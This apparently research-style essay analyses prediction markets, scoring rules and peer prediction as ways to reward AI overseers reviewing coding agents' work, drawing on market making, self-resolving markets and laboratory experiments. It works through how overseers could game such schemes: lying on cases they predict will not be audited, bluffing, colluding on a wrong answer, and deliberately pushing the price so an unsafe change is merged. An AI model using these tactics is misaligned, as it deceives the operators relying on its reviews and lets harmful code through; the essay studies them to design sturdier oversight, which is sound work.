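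Rare audits also make the payments much noisier. The standard deviation of the code overseer's payment rises from 0.55 to 5.9, so it takes about 110 times as many cases to measure the average payment equally well. The number of audits needed stays roughly the same, so a training run learns from the audits and gains little from more trades alone.

Capping the large payments would reduce the noise but weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the trainer limits every reward to between −10 and 10. An overseer that assigns a probability of 0.8 expects a reward of 6 if an audit happens, whether it moves the price to 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99, because each move earns 10 if it proves right and −10 if it proves wrong.

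All of this assumes that overseers can't predict which cases the operator will audit. Suppose the operator audits one code change in a hundred but always picks from the one in ten that come with automated tests. An overseer that notices the pattern knows that its payments on those changes are worth ten times what the operator intended and its payments on the others are worth nothing. Its average payment looks normal. An overseer with limited computing time will spend all of it on the changes with tests. One that wants bad changes merged can lie about the others and still keep its full payment and a perfect record.

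The chance of an audit must not depend on the truth either. Incidents settle some cases without any audit, but they happen mostly when something is wrong. Suppose the truth comes out for 5% of unsafe changes and 1% of safe ones. An overseer that believes *p* then does best by reporting

$$\frac{5p}{5p+(1-p)},$$

so one that believes 0.2 reports 0.56. The operator can correct this by dividing by 0.05 or 0.01 as appropriate, but only if it knows those rates.

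An operator may want to audit more often when the final price is high. This is fine as long as the operator divides the payout by the audit probability at that price, and every price carries some chance of an audit. If some prices ruled out an audit, an overseer facing a loss could avoid it by pushing the price into that range. Markets that guide decisions have a similar problem, and Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that their operators have to randomise so that every action has some chance of being chosen. In the payments case, the operator would have to investigate some of the changes it had blocked as thoroughly as those it had merged.

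Audits can also be wrong. If an audit gets the answer wrong one time in ten, whatever the truth, an overseer that assigns a probability of 0.2 will report 0.26, and an operator that knows the error rate can recover the original 0.2. Deception is harder to correct for because the auditor's mistakes aren't random. The overseers would learn which lies fool the auditor and predict that the audit will accept them.

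### Paying on a person's considered judgment

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, accepts that the payment will depend on somebody's opinion, and tries to make it the opinion that person would hold after hearing every relevant argument. The proposal trains two models, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that it thinks the person will give at the end.
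2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes a statement meant to move the prediction as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the statement and makes a new prediction. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the arguer reaches a limit.
4. The person reads all the statements and gives a final probability *p*\*.
5. The predictor's loss for each prediction $p_t$ is $-p^*\ln p_t-(1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t)$. The arguer's reward for each statement is $|p_{t+1}-p_t|$.

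The predictor's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with the person's opinion, *p*\*, in place of the true outcome, so the predictor minimizes its expected loss by outputting the expected value of *p*\*. After training, the operator discards the arguer and keeps the predictor. If everything has gone well, the predictor can immediately estimate what the person would think after hearing all the arguments.

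Hubinger got the idea by considering a trader that can influence the event it bets on. If the price is 0.5 and the trader can raise the true probability to 0.8, each dollar it bets returns $1.60 on average. Such a trader looks for the action that moves the probability furthest from the price, so the price is stable only if no action would move the probability far from it. In the proposal, arguments take the place of actions.

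The arguer has to be myopic. Suppose the predictor in the payments case takes each statement at face value, and the arguer knows all three facts.

| Arguer | Order of its statements | Predictions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Deleted check and side route together, then the gateway | 0.5, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Plans ahead | Deleted check, then the gateway, then the side route | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.85 | 1.35 |

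If the arguer made every trade under a market scoring rule, the extra swings would cancel out. Here, every movement in either direction adds to its reward. Hubinger acknowledges Katja Grace's older proposal to reward a liar each time it changes your mind. Paul Christiano had decided that this wouldn't work because the liar would break its information into small pieces. Hubinger thinks requiring myopia is acceptable, since debate also needs models that don't plan from one debate to the next. Detecting whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans.

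The method finds the opinion that survives all the arguments, but that opinion may still be wrong. Hubinger says that a person might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones. A partial remedy is to attach to each statement a copy of the version of the arguer that wrote it. The next version can question that copy and inspect its internal workings, and earns a large reward if it exposes a lie that moved the prediction. One commenter pointed out that an arguer might instead find an opening statement that persuades the person to stop reading.

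A single arguer doesn't pool anyone's knowledge, but several overseers could take turns in the role, or trade shares that pay *p*\*. Ostrovsky's theorem would then be about how well the price predicts the person's verdict. But the theorem assumes that trading doesn't affect what the shares are worth, and an overseer that argues while it trades is trying to change the verdict that sets the payout.

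### How hard a question could market making answer?

The comments under Hubinger's post contain a long dispute about this. The main critic was Rohin Shah of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. Both sides used a measure from Irving and colleagues' debate paper, which is the set of problems that a polynomial-time program, standing in for the person, could solve with the help of perfect models. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. Each class of problems in the table contains the ones above it.

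| Class | Which problems it contains |
|---|---|
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check |
| PSPACE | Those a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Those a program can solve in exponential time |
| NEXP | Those where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time |
| R | Those that some program always solves eventually |

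Shah argued that debate corresponds to PSPACE and market making only to NP. Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, the honest side says what each half adds up to. An opponent that disagrees about the total must dispute one of the halves, and the debate moves to that half. After ten such steps, the dispute is about a single number, which the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the arguer's figure for either half, so the arguer must show the person all 1,023 additions.

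Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor. Suppose the person listens to only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the arguer can say that the sum is that number. For a longer list, it can say that the predictor gives *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and that *x* + *y* = *z*. If the predictor is wrong about a single number, the arguer can correct it and earn a reward, so a predictor that leaves the arguer nothing to gain must be right about single numbers. It must then be right about pairs, then about lists of four, and so on. Such a predictor gives the right total without a long transcript.

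Hubinger claimed that market making reaches R, when the best result for debate at the time was NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the proofs. Market making reaches at least EXP, and R if the statements can contain pointers, which are references to texts too long for the person to read. In the proof for R, the question is whether a program will accept its input. The person listens only to arguments that the program's next step leads to a certain state and that the predictor expects the program to accept, or reject, from that state. Because the program eventually stops, correct answers spread backwards from its last step. These results are about perfect models, and Hubinger notes that the person need not be able to verify the answer.

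Shah's main objection was that this requires the person to trust the predictor on questions they can't check. Early in training, the predictor will often be wrong, and the arguer can cite its wrong answers. The person would then give feedback as if those answers were right. Another commenter added that the errors build up. If each of the 1,023 additions had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the whole chain would be right about once in 29,000 attempts. A third commenter expected correctness to "creep up" from short lists to long ones, but admitted that most questions outside mathematics have no obvious simpler version to start from.

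Without simpler versions, arguments can go in circles. In Shah's example, the arguer supports "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and supports "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the belief that 8 − 5 = 2. A debater could point out a circle if it was short enough to fit into the debate. Hubinger believed the person could in principle insist on ever-smaller claims for anything computable, but Shah doubted people could do so in practice. I think Shah's point matters more for oversight, because "Is this plan deceptive?" doesn't break down into smaller questions of the same kind the way a sum does.

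Shah also doubted that training would lead to the truth, even when the true answer could be reached. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads, and a person has to say how many do. Both models can see every coin. The person sees only the coins the arguer reveals, one per statement, and counts each of the others as half a head. If the arguer reveals ten coins at random, the person's final answer will be about 501. The predictor can't know which coins the arguer will reveal, so each one moves its prediction by about half a head, and the arguer earns about 0.5 each time. If the predictor had settled on a fixed answer, the arguer would have earned nothing. The arguer therefore gains by revealing facts unpredictably, a few at a time, or by sometimes saying nothing.

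Hubinger answered that a myopic arguer would not do this. Shah replied that it would, since random reveals earn more even on a single step, once the predictor has adapted to them. They disagreed about what "myopic" meant. Hubinger meant an arguer that treats the predictor as fixed and ignores how its own habits have shaped the predictor's training. When Shah asked how to train such a model, Hubinger said that ordinary methods at least don't discourage this kind of myopia, but that guaranteeing it would take extra constraints, and nobody knew whether these would work. Shah guessed that the scheme would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data.

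Nobody in the thread had run the experiment. Holmes later built a toy version with openly available models for a 2024 course (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*), but left out the training steps, which the argument was about.

### Judging each contribution at the end

Hubinger's arguer earns as much for misleading the predictor as for correcting it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how paying for information as soon as it arrives rewards half-truths. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has probability 0.1. A persuasive claim raises that estimate to 0.4, and further context lowers it to 0.2. If the buyer values information by the expected improvement in their logarithmic score, the claim alone is worth 0.31 and the claim with its context is worth 0.04, so a seller that knows both will withhold the context.

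Their remedy is to wait until nobody has anything to add and then value every contribution using all the information. The table covers the case where one overseer makes the claim and another supplies the context.

| Contribution | Effect on the forecast | Value on arrival | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Context | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first overseer now loses by making the claim alone, whereas it would have earned 0.04 by giving both facts at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this mechanism as a generalisation of Hubinger's scheme, because it also works for decisions other than forecasts. After each contribution, the person notes which option they would choose, and at the end they judge how much each change of mind helped.

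In equilibrium, the first overseer provides information that nobody can profitably add to, and the others say nothing. The result assumes that all the overseers are copies of one model with the same knowledge, so it is about drawing out what one model knows rather than pooling what several know. The operator must also leave the number of overseers open, because a fixed group could collude to maximize its total reward. The chance that another overseer will join and expose the scheme should discourage this.

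The paper shows with a counterexample that the equilibrium doesn't always bring out the best information. One argument correctly favours option 1 over option 0. A cheap rebuttal makes option 0 look better. A reply to the rebuttal would settle the matter in favour of option 1, but producing it costs 100. The reply isn't worth its cost, so the first overseer, expecting the rebuttal, never makes the correct argument. This could easily happen in code review, where it takes one sentence to say "the gateway already checks that" but may take days of reading logs to show that the gateway misses some requests.

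The same paper applies the idea to buying information. A buyer sends a language model to inspect the information on offer, and the model can buy more information to help it judge what it is inspecting. The buyer needs to keep what it learns along the way. In the paper's example, a buyer choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While deciding whether to buy those facts, it also learns that boiling makes legumes safe. If it forgets this before choosing the meal, it will choose rice.

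### Paying on the last overseer's forecast

An operator could drop the person and settle a market at its own final price. Researchers once did this with a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, because the replications took longer than planned. The market was later found to have predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this accuracy isn't evidence for the method, since the traders had expected an ordinary settlement. If they had known the market would settle at its own price, they would have been trading what the review calls "a bubble without a fundamental value".

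Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that tries to avoid this problem. Each overseer forecasts once, in turn, and after each forecast the market closes with a small probability α. The last *k* overseers receive a flat fee. For everyone else, the last forecast *r* takes the place of the true answer, so an overseer that changes the forecast from $q^{\text{old}}$ to $q^{\text{new}}$ receives

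$$\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{q_i^{\text{new}}}{q_i^{\text{old}}}.$$

For example, suppose an overseer moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. If the last forecast is 0.95, the overseer earns 0.95 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.48. If the last forecast is 0.2, the overseer loses 1.17.

The last overseer has seen every earlier forecast and has evidence of its own, so its forecast can stand in for the truth. If an overseer is honest and the others believe it, its best estimate of the last forecast is its own forecast. But an overseer can influence the last forecast, and the formula pays more for agreement at 0.95 than at 0.6, so overseers have an incentive to exaggerate.

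Suppose each overseer's evidence about a transcript is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and weak evidence 60%. The market opens at 0.5, and the first overseer has weak evidence of deception. It can honestly report 0.6, or report 0.9 as if its evidence were strong.

| Overseers still to come | Expected payment for reporting 0.6 | Expected payment for reporting 0.9 |
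|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With three or more honest overseers still to come, their evidence outweighs the exaggeration and this particular lie no longer pays. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy at any price, and against any other lie, if the number of later overseers is more than

$$\frac{1}{-\ln(1-\delta)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}{8\,\bigl(\tau\,\eta(1-\eta)\bigr)^2}\right).$$

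Here η is the lowest probability of any observation given either answer, and δ measures how differently the observations are distributed under the two answers. Each observation multiplies the odds by some factor, and τ is the smallest gap between the logarithms of two observations' factors. In the example, the formula gives 36 overseers. It would give 6 if each overseer's evidence were simply right 80% of the time.

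This gets expensive when each scored forecast needs many overseers after it. If the operator wants ten scored forecasts on average and needs 36 overseers after each, it has to set α to 1/46 and run 46 overseers, most of them for a flat fee. It could instead end the market with overseers it already trusts.

The main difficulty is that the facts in the payments case are complements, while the theorem requires a common prior and evidence that is independent given the answer. If that market happened to stop after the gateway overseer lowered the forecast to 0.3, the code overseer would lose 0.50 for correctly reporting that a check was missing.

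### Peer prediction

The self-resolving market is a sequential form of peer prediction, which pays for a report according to how it relates to other reports. The obvious version pays two overseers when they agree, but it fails when problems are rare. Suppose one output in ten is unsafe, and two overseers each judge outputs correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one overseer judges an output unsafe, the probability that the other does too is only 0.38, because most such judgments are false alarms. The first overseer is therefore more likely to be paid if it reports "safe".

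A better rule pays for information about the other's report. If overseer *s* reports $A_s$ and overseer *t* reports $A_t$, the payment to *s* is

$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

In the example, each overseer flags 26% of outputs. If the first flags an output, the chance that the second also flags it rises from 0.26 to 0.385. The first earns ln(0.385/0.26) = 0.39 for a flag if the second agrees and loses 0.18 if it doesn't. When the first sees a problem, its expected payout is 0.04 if it reports the problem and −0.04 if it says "safe".

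*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used this rule to score language models' written answers. A separate expert model, which can be much weaker than the models it helps to score, estimates how likely participant A's answer is before and after seeing participant B's answer. B's score is the difference between the two estimates. To help it predict, the expert also sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions. If everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

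Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. This second round of training never used the correct answers, and the expert had only 135 million parameters, but the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

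Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from copies of the same model instructed to deceive. A judge rating the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even beyond a factor of 100. They suggest that an expert too weak to answer the question on its own relies more on the answer it sees, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one hurts it more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

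The scores are less reliable on individual questions, where the honest copy outscored the deceptive one between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The correlation between the average score for a subject and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether a plan is deceptive may well be more like the humanities than mathematics.

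### When agreeing on the wrong answer pays

Peer prediction has uninformative equilibria, in which every overseer gives the same report whatever it has seen. The logarithmic formula pays nothing for these reports, because a report that never varies doesn't help predict another. Swapped labels are a bigger problem in principle. If every overseer says "safe" when it means "unsafe" and vice versa, the reports predict each other as well as honest ones would, so they earn the same payments.

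In the self-resolving market, overseers who all repeat the opening price also earn nothing. But if they agree in advance that the answer will be 0.99, the first one to trade moves the price from 0.5 to 0.99 and earns 0.64. None of the others can gain by departing from the plan. If they had been honest and the price had ended at 0.85, the group would have earned 0.27 in total.

Overseers can earn such rewards without planning to. Suppose two copies of a model share the quirk of flagging every code change longer than 200 lines, and half of all changes are that long. Each copy's report predicts the other's perfectly, so each earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per change, while the two honest overseers in the earlier example average 0.01. The theorem that honest reporting earns the most doesn't rule this out, because it covers only overseers that report or distort their own answers, not those that base their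 reports on something else they can all see. Training on these payments would strengthen any such shared quirk.

Qiu and colleagues tested how the scores change as the number of deceivers grows. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honesty scored better than deception when one participant was deceptive, but deception scored better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceivers did not try to coordinate, so these results may understate the danger.

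A few audits would make some of these schemes unprofitable. Suppose the operator of a self-resolving market settles a random share of cases by audit and the rest on the last forecast. If an output has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe, an overseer that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.99 expects to lose 3.45 on an audited case and earn 0.64 on an unaudited one. It loses on average once the operator audits more than 16% of cases. If the operator multiplies the payments on audited cases by ten, auditing 1.8% of cases is enough.

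## Laboratory markets with human traders

In a laboratory market, the experimenter writes the question, gives the traders their evidence and knows the answer. The experimenter can therefore calculate in advance the fully revealing price, the one that would reflect everything the traders know between them, and then measure how far the actual price ends up from it. Nobody can do this for a stock exchange, because nobody knows everything its traders know.

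### Traders who each rule out one answer

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). Groups of eight or twelve students traded certificates whose payoff depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. Before each trading period, every trader learned one state that had not occurred. If the state was X, half the traders knew it was not Y and the other half knew it was not Z. Any two traders with different clues could have worked out the state by talking. Everybody knew the odds and how the experimenters distributed the clues. The market was a double auction, in which traders call out offers to buy or sell and anyone can accept.

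In one market, a certificate paid every holder 50 francs (the experimental currency) in state X, 240 in Y and 490 in Z, and the three states were equally likely. Suppose the state is X. Traders who know that it is not Y estimate the certificate's value at 270, and those who know that it is not Z estimate 145. A trader with the clue "not X" would estimate 365 and would buy at 300. If nobody buys at that price, the others can infer that nobody has that clue, so the state must be X and the certificate is worth 50.

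Plott and Sunder compared prices with three predictions. The fully revealing price is the prediction if traders make inferences like this one. The prior-information price is the prediction if traders use only their own clue and the known odds, so that the price rises to the highest estimate. The maximin price is the prediction if traders never pay more than the lowest payoff they still think possible.

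| State | Fully revealing price | Prior-information price | Maximin price |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| Y | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| Z | 490 | 365 | 240 |

When a market had a single certificate that paid different traders different amounts, prices did not reveal the state. In one such market, described in Plott and Sunder's 1983 working paper, prices drifted upwards and then stayed about the same whatever the state was. Traders knew only their own payoffs, so they could not tell whether a high bid came from someone with good news or someone with a high payoff.

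Prices did approach the fully revealing level when the certificate paid everyone the same. In one of these markets, the average price in each of the last five periods was within one franc of that level. Prices also approached it when payoffs differed between traders but the experimenters replaced the certificate with three securities, each paying in only one state. Anyone who bids for the security that pays in state X must think X is possible, however much it would pay them.

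### A failed replication

The evidence that prices could reveal the state came from five markets. The fully revealing price predicted best in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with five observations.

In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues ran each of the five markets four more times, with 144 students in total, and largely failed to reproduce the result. The prior-information price had a lower average prediction error than the fully revealing price. A 2019 draft of the study lists the average prices alongside the original ones. The table shows three securities that paid off, each in the last period in which its state occurred.

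| Security | Fully revealing price | Original price | Price in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first market | 230 | 215 | 98 |
| Y, first market | 160 | 158 | 107 |
| Z, second market | 600 | 449 | 362 |

In a 2020 draft, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet and colleagues calculate how far this should change a reader's mind. A reader who started with a 50% credence that the fully revealing price predicts better than the prior-information price should have raised it to 95% after the original experiment and lowered it to 0.2% after the replication. The calculation assumes that any effect is as large as the original experiment suggested, so a weaker tendency towards full revelation is still possible.

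Corgnet and colleagues then tried a combination that Plott and Sunder had not tested, with identical payoffs and a separate security for each state.

| | Payoffs differ between traders | Payoffs are identical |
|---|---|---|
| **One security** | Original: failed | Original: worked. Replication: failed |
| **One security per state** | Original: worked. Replication: failed | New experiment: worked |

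In all eight sessions of the new experiment, each with twelve traders, prices were closer to the fully revealing level than to either alternative. Traders needed practice before prices came this close. In one design, the Z security paid 525 francs if the state was Z. Its average price was 230 francs the first time Z occurred and 510 the last time.

Even then, traders overpriced some worthless securities. In that last Z period, the X security, which paid 125 in state X and nothing otherwise, still sold for 63 on average. Traders who ended a period having sold more securities than they owned paid a penalty of at least 300 francs for each extra one, which may have discouraged them from correcting the price. The LMSR doesn't have this problem, because its prices always add up to 1 and an overseer can bet against an answer by buying the others.

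The failures with one security and identical payoffs are informative because that security is separable. Ostrovsky's test involves assigning points to the clues "not X", "not Y" and "not Z". Each state corresponds to a different pair of clues, and the points can be chosen to give the three pairs any totals, so the totals can always have the signs the test requires. The theorem therefore guarantees full revelation under a market scoring rule with unlimited trading. The replication doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover a double auction that closes after seven minutes. But separability was not enough to get people to the right price in that time.

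A market that prices only "safe" and "unsafe" is more like the single-security markets than the successful ones, because many combinations of facts lead to the same payoff. This strengthens the case for adding securities on the underlying facts, as Chen and colleagues proposed. In the payments case, one security could pay out if the agent deleted a check, and another if requests can bypass the gateway.

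Identical payoffs are easier to arrange for AI overseers than for investors, because the operator sets the overseers' rewards. But an overseer that wants the change merged for its own reasons has a different payoff from the others, and the replication suggests that a full set of securities would not reliably make up for that difference.

### How much private information reaches the price

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, used a large number of experimental markets to estimate how much of the traders' information was in the price. Testing which of three predictions fits best doesn't show this. The experimenters had recorded exactly what information the traders held, so Page and Siemroth could make separate estimates for public information, which everybody saw, and private information. They found that prices contained almost all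 of the public information but less than half of the private information.

If two overseers on a panel each arrive at 0.8 from independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies 0.94. A price that took in half of that evidence, measured in log odds, would stop at 0.8, which is no better than hearing from only one of them.

The language models that Li and colleagues tested had a similar bias towards shared facts. In oversight, the shared material is often the coding agent's own description of its work. A price that reflects all of that description but less than half of what the overseers found for themselves will be biased towards the agent's account.

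*Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) found that traders sought less information of their own when experimenters released a public signal. Prices also became less informative, mainly because traders gave that signal too much weight. An operator might therefore get a better verdict by showing the overseers the agent's summary only after they have inspected the evidence.

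A market price can be stable without reflecting what traders know. In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) report on markets in which prices had no correlation with the assets' true values, yet still settled into norms that had developed within the group of traders.

### Panels of three

Twelve traders would be a large panel of overseers, but Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested groups of three Caltech students. In the simple task, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, which had a 20% and a 40% chance of heads. Each student privately saw two to four flips of that coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. In the complex task, there were three coins in an unknown order, two of them linked, and the group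 had to forecast all eight possible combinations of heads and tails.

Healy and colleagues compared a double auction and a market scoring rule with parimutuel betting, the racetrack system in which winning tickets share the pool, and with an iterated poll. In the poll, students submitted forecasts over five rounds, seeing the average before each revision. Everyone then received the logarithmic score of the final average.

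The table gives the average distance between the final forecast and the fully revealing one. The last column counts the periods with trade in which the group's forecast moved the wrong way from the starting odds, which Healy and colleagues call a mirage.

| Mechanism | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Mirages, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 |
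| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 7 of 32 |
| Parimutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 | 7 of 23 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 3 of 32 |

With eight outcomes, the poll and the market scoring rule both beat the double auction, and the difference between the poll and the scoring rule could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The published article, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also concludes that the poll beats the double auction when information is complex.

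With two outcomes, the usual form of an oversight question, the market scoring rule had the largest error, although the evidence that it was worse than the poll is weak (p = 0.10). The true chance of heads could only be 20% or 40%, so any forecast in that range would have had an error of at most 0.28. The rule's average error was 0.419, so some groups must have ended with forecasts that no sequence of flips could have justified. Only four groups used each mechanism in each task, and each group stayed together for eight periods, so one confused student could affect many of the results.

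The market scoring rule is especially vulnerable to such a student because the last trade sets the final forecast. In the simple task, that forecast was worse than average in 18 of 32 periods. In the poll, the last individual report was worse than average in 28 periods, but the averaged forecast was worse than average in only 8. An operator could reduce this risk by letting the other overseers correct the last trade, though that would also give the last trader a reason to wait for another turn.

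With eight outcomes, the double auction had a different problem. The students had to watch eight securities, and 46% of their trades were in the two busiest. The rules of the task fixed the chance of three tails at 24/75 regardless of what anyone had seen, but even for this outcome, the double auction's price was further off than the other mechanisms' prices. Software traders are less likely to run out of attention in this way.

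The payment rule probably helped the poll too, because paying everyone for the final forecast removes the reason to mislead. Healy and colleagues counted traders who first moved the forecast away from the fully revealing one and later moved it back, as a bluffer would. They found 14 in the double auction, 12 in parimutuel betting, 5 in the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. The free-riding that Ban worried about did not stop the poll from doing well in groups of three.

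Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory of waiting and bluffing more directly, using market scoring rules. They varied how they divided information among the traders and whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked. Markets with a fixed order were more accurate. When traders in the fixed-order markets had complementary pieces of evidence, prices reflected information more slowly and traders delayed more, as the theory predicts, but the traders did not bluff more. Results did not differ significantly between stating probabilities and buying and selling shares, which is consistent with the mathematical equivalence of the two forms.

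The result on trading order is the most useful to an operator, because it is easy to make AI overseers take turns. The lack of extra bluffing is less reassuring, because a successful bluff requires planning several moves ahead and predicting how others will respond, and a model that is better at this than a student might bluff more.

### Two groups that cannot see each other's prices

Sometimes an operator cannot put all the overseers in one market, for example because two sets of files must be kept confidential from each other. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, tested a similar arrangement with 216 students in Shanghai. The states and clues followed Plott and Sunder's design, with identical payoffs and a security for each state. But the four traders with one clue and the four with the other traded in separate markets, and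 neither side could see the other's prices. The only link was intermediaries who had no clue of their own but could trade in both markets. Nine groups of 14 had six intermediaries each, and nine groups of 10 had two each.

An intermediary can work out the state from the two sets of prices. If the traders on the left won't pay for X and those on the right won't pay for Z, the state must be Y. When the intermediary buys the Y securities, their prices rise in both markets, and the informed traders can learn the state too.

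With six intermediaries, prices were closer from the start to the fully revealing level than to the prior-information level, but with two, this was true only in the second half of the experiment. Choo and colleagues also estimated how quickly the remaining error shrank during a round.

| | Error removed every 30 seconds, early rounds | Error removed every 30 seconds, late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Six intermediaries | 38% | 35% |
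| Two intermediaries | 14% | 26% |

The difference in the late rounds could be chance. After each round, the students could earn money by naming the state. In the late rounds with two intermediaries, the informed traders were right 84% of the time and the intermediaries 95%. Guessing from only their starting information, they would have been right 50% and 33% of the time, respectively.

A few overseers that see only prices could therefore connect two panels that must not share evidence, but they would earn high profits. When there were only two intermediaries, they earned more than the traders who had supplied the information. With six, competition reduced their profits to about the same level as everyone else's.

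The groups with two intermediaries seem to have relied partly on offers that nobody accepted, which still show what a trader is willing to pay. An LMSR has no such offers because every trade goes through immediately, so overseers using one could learn only from the prices.

Choo and colleagues also mention that, in equilibrium, trades should happen only at the fully revealing price, yet traders cannot discover that price unless somebody first trades at a different one. People get past this by trading even when the no-trade theorem implies they shouldn't. Careful AI overseers might never start trading, which is another reason to use a subsidised market scoring rule.

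### From students to AI overseers

People differ in how well they read prices, and this affects the whole market. *Revisiting Information Aggregation in Asset Markets* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, 2015) found that prices were more likely to be fully revealing when traders scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. This might partly explain the failed replication. The five original markets used students from Caltech and the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, while the replication used undergraduates at Chapman University in California.

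A capable overseer cannot get all of this benefit alone. In the certificate example, the absence of bids at 300 is informative only if a trader with the clue "not X" would have bid. If the other traders are careless, missing bids are weak evidence, and the best reasoner is right to ignore them. Operators who mix strong and weak models on one panel may therefore lose some of what the strong models could have inferred.

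The students also had little money at stake. Their average earnings in the replication ranged from about $16 to $54, plus a participation fee, for sessions of two to three and a half hours. Larger prizes might have made them concentrate. For an AI overseer in training, the equivalent of these stakes is the size of the market payment relative to the noise and any other rewards.

In other ways, the students had an easier task than overseers would. The experimenters told them the exact odds and how the clues were distributed, and in most of these experiments the students played the same game many times with the same people. Overseers examining a new kind of agent would have to guess the odds and what their colleagues had seen. Even knowing the exact odds does not guarantee success. The pairs in Galanis and colleagues' ambiguity experiment knew them and were still sometimes far from the truth.

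An operator can run the same kind of test on its own panel. It can plant a flaw in a piece of code, divide the evidence among the overseers and ask a fresh copy of one of them to judge all the evidence. The gap between that judgment and the market's final price shows how much information the market has lost. Plott and Sunder had to recruit students for each of their eleven markets, but an operator could repeat this test thousands of times and vary the securities, the trading order and the mix of models.

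## Traders who want the price to be wrong

An overseer that bluffs still wants the final price to be right, because it profits by correcting the price at the end, but an overseer that favours the agent under review wants the final price to be wrong. If the operator merges changes that look safe, this second overseer gains from a low price and may accept a loss in the market to get one. Limiting each overseer to one trade removes the reason to bluff under the LMSR, but it doesn't help here because this overseer may need only one trade to lower the price.

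The problem arises only if the overseer cares about the decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that a risk-neutral trader has no reason to distort the price merely because it prefers one outcome to another. An overseer that hopes the code is safe can't make it safe by trading, but an overseer that wants the code merged can influence whether it is merged by moving the price.

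### What a push costs

Suppose the price in the payments case stands at 0.8, and the gateway overseer agrees with it but moves it to 0.3 anyway. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected loss is

$$b\left(0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)=0.534\,b.$$

The honest gateway overseer made the same move after finding a second check, expecting to earn 0.58*b* from it, so nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the price.

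Let *B* be how much the overseer values having the change merged, in the same units as its market payments. If the push is certain to work, it is worthwhile whenever *B* exceeds 0.534*b*. To deter it, the operator needs *b* to exceed *B*/0.534 = 1.87*B*. With an even opening price, the operator's maximum loss is *b* ln 2, so it must be prepared to lose up to 1.30*B*.

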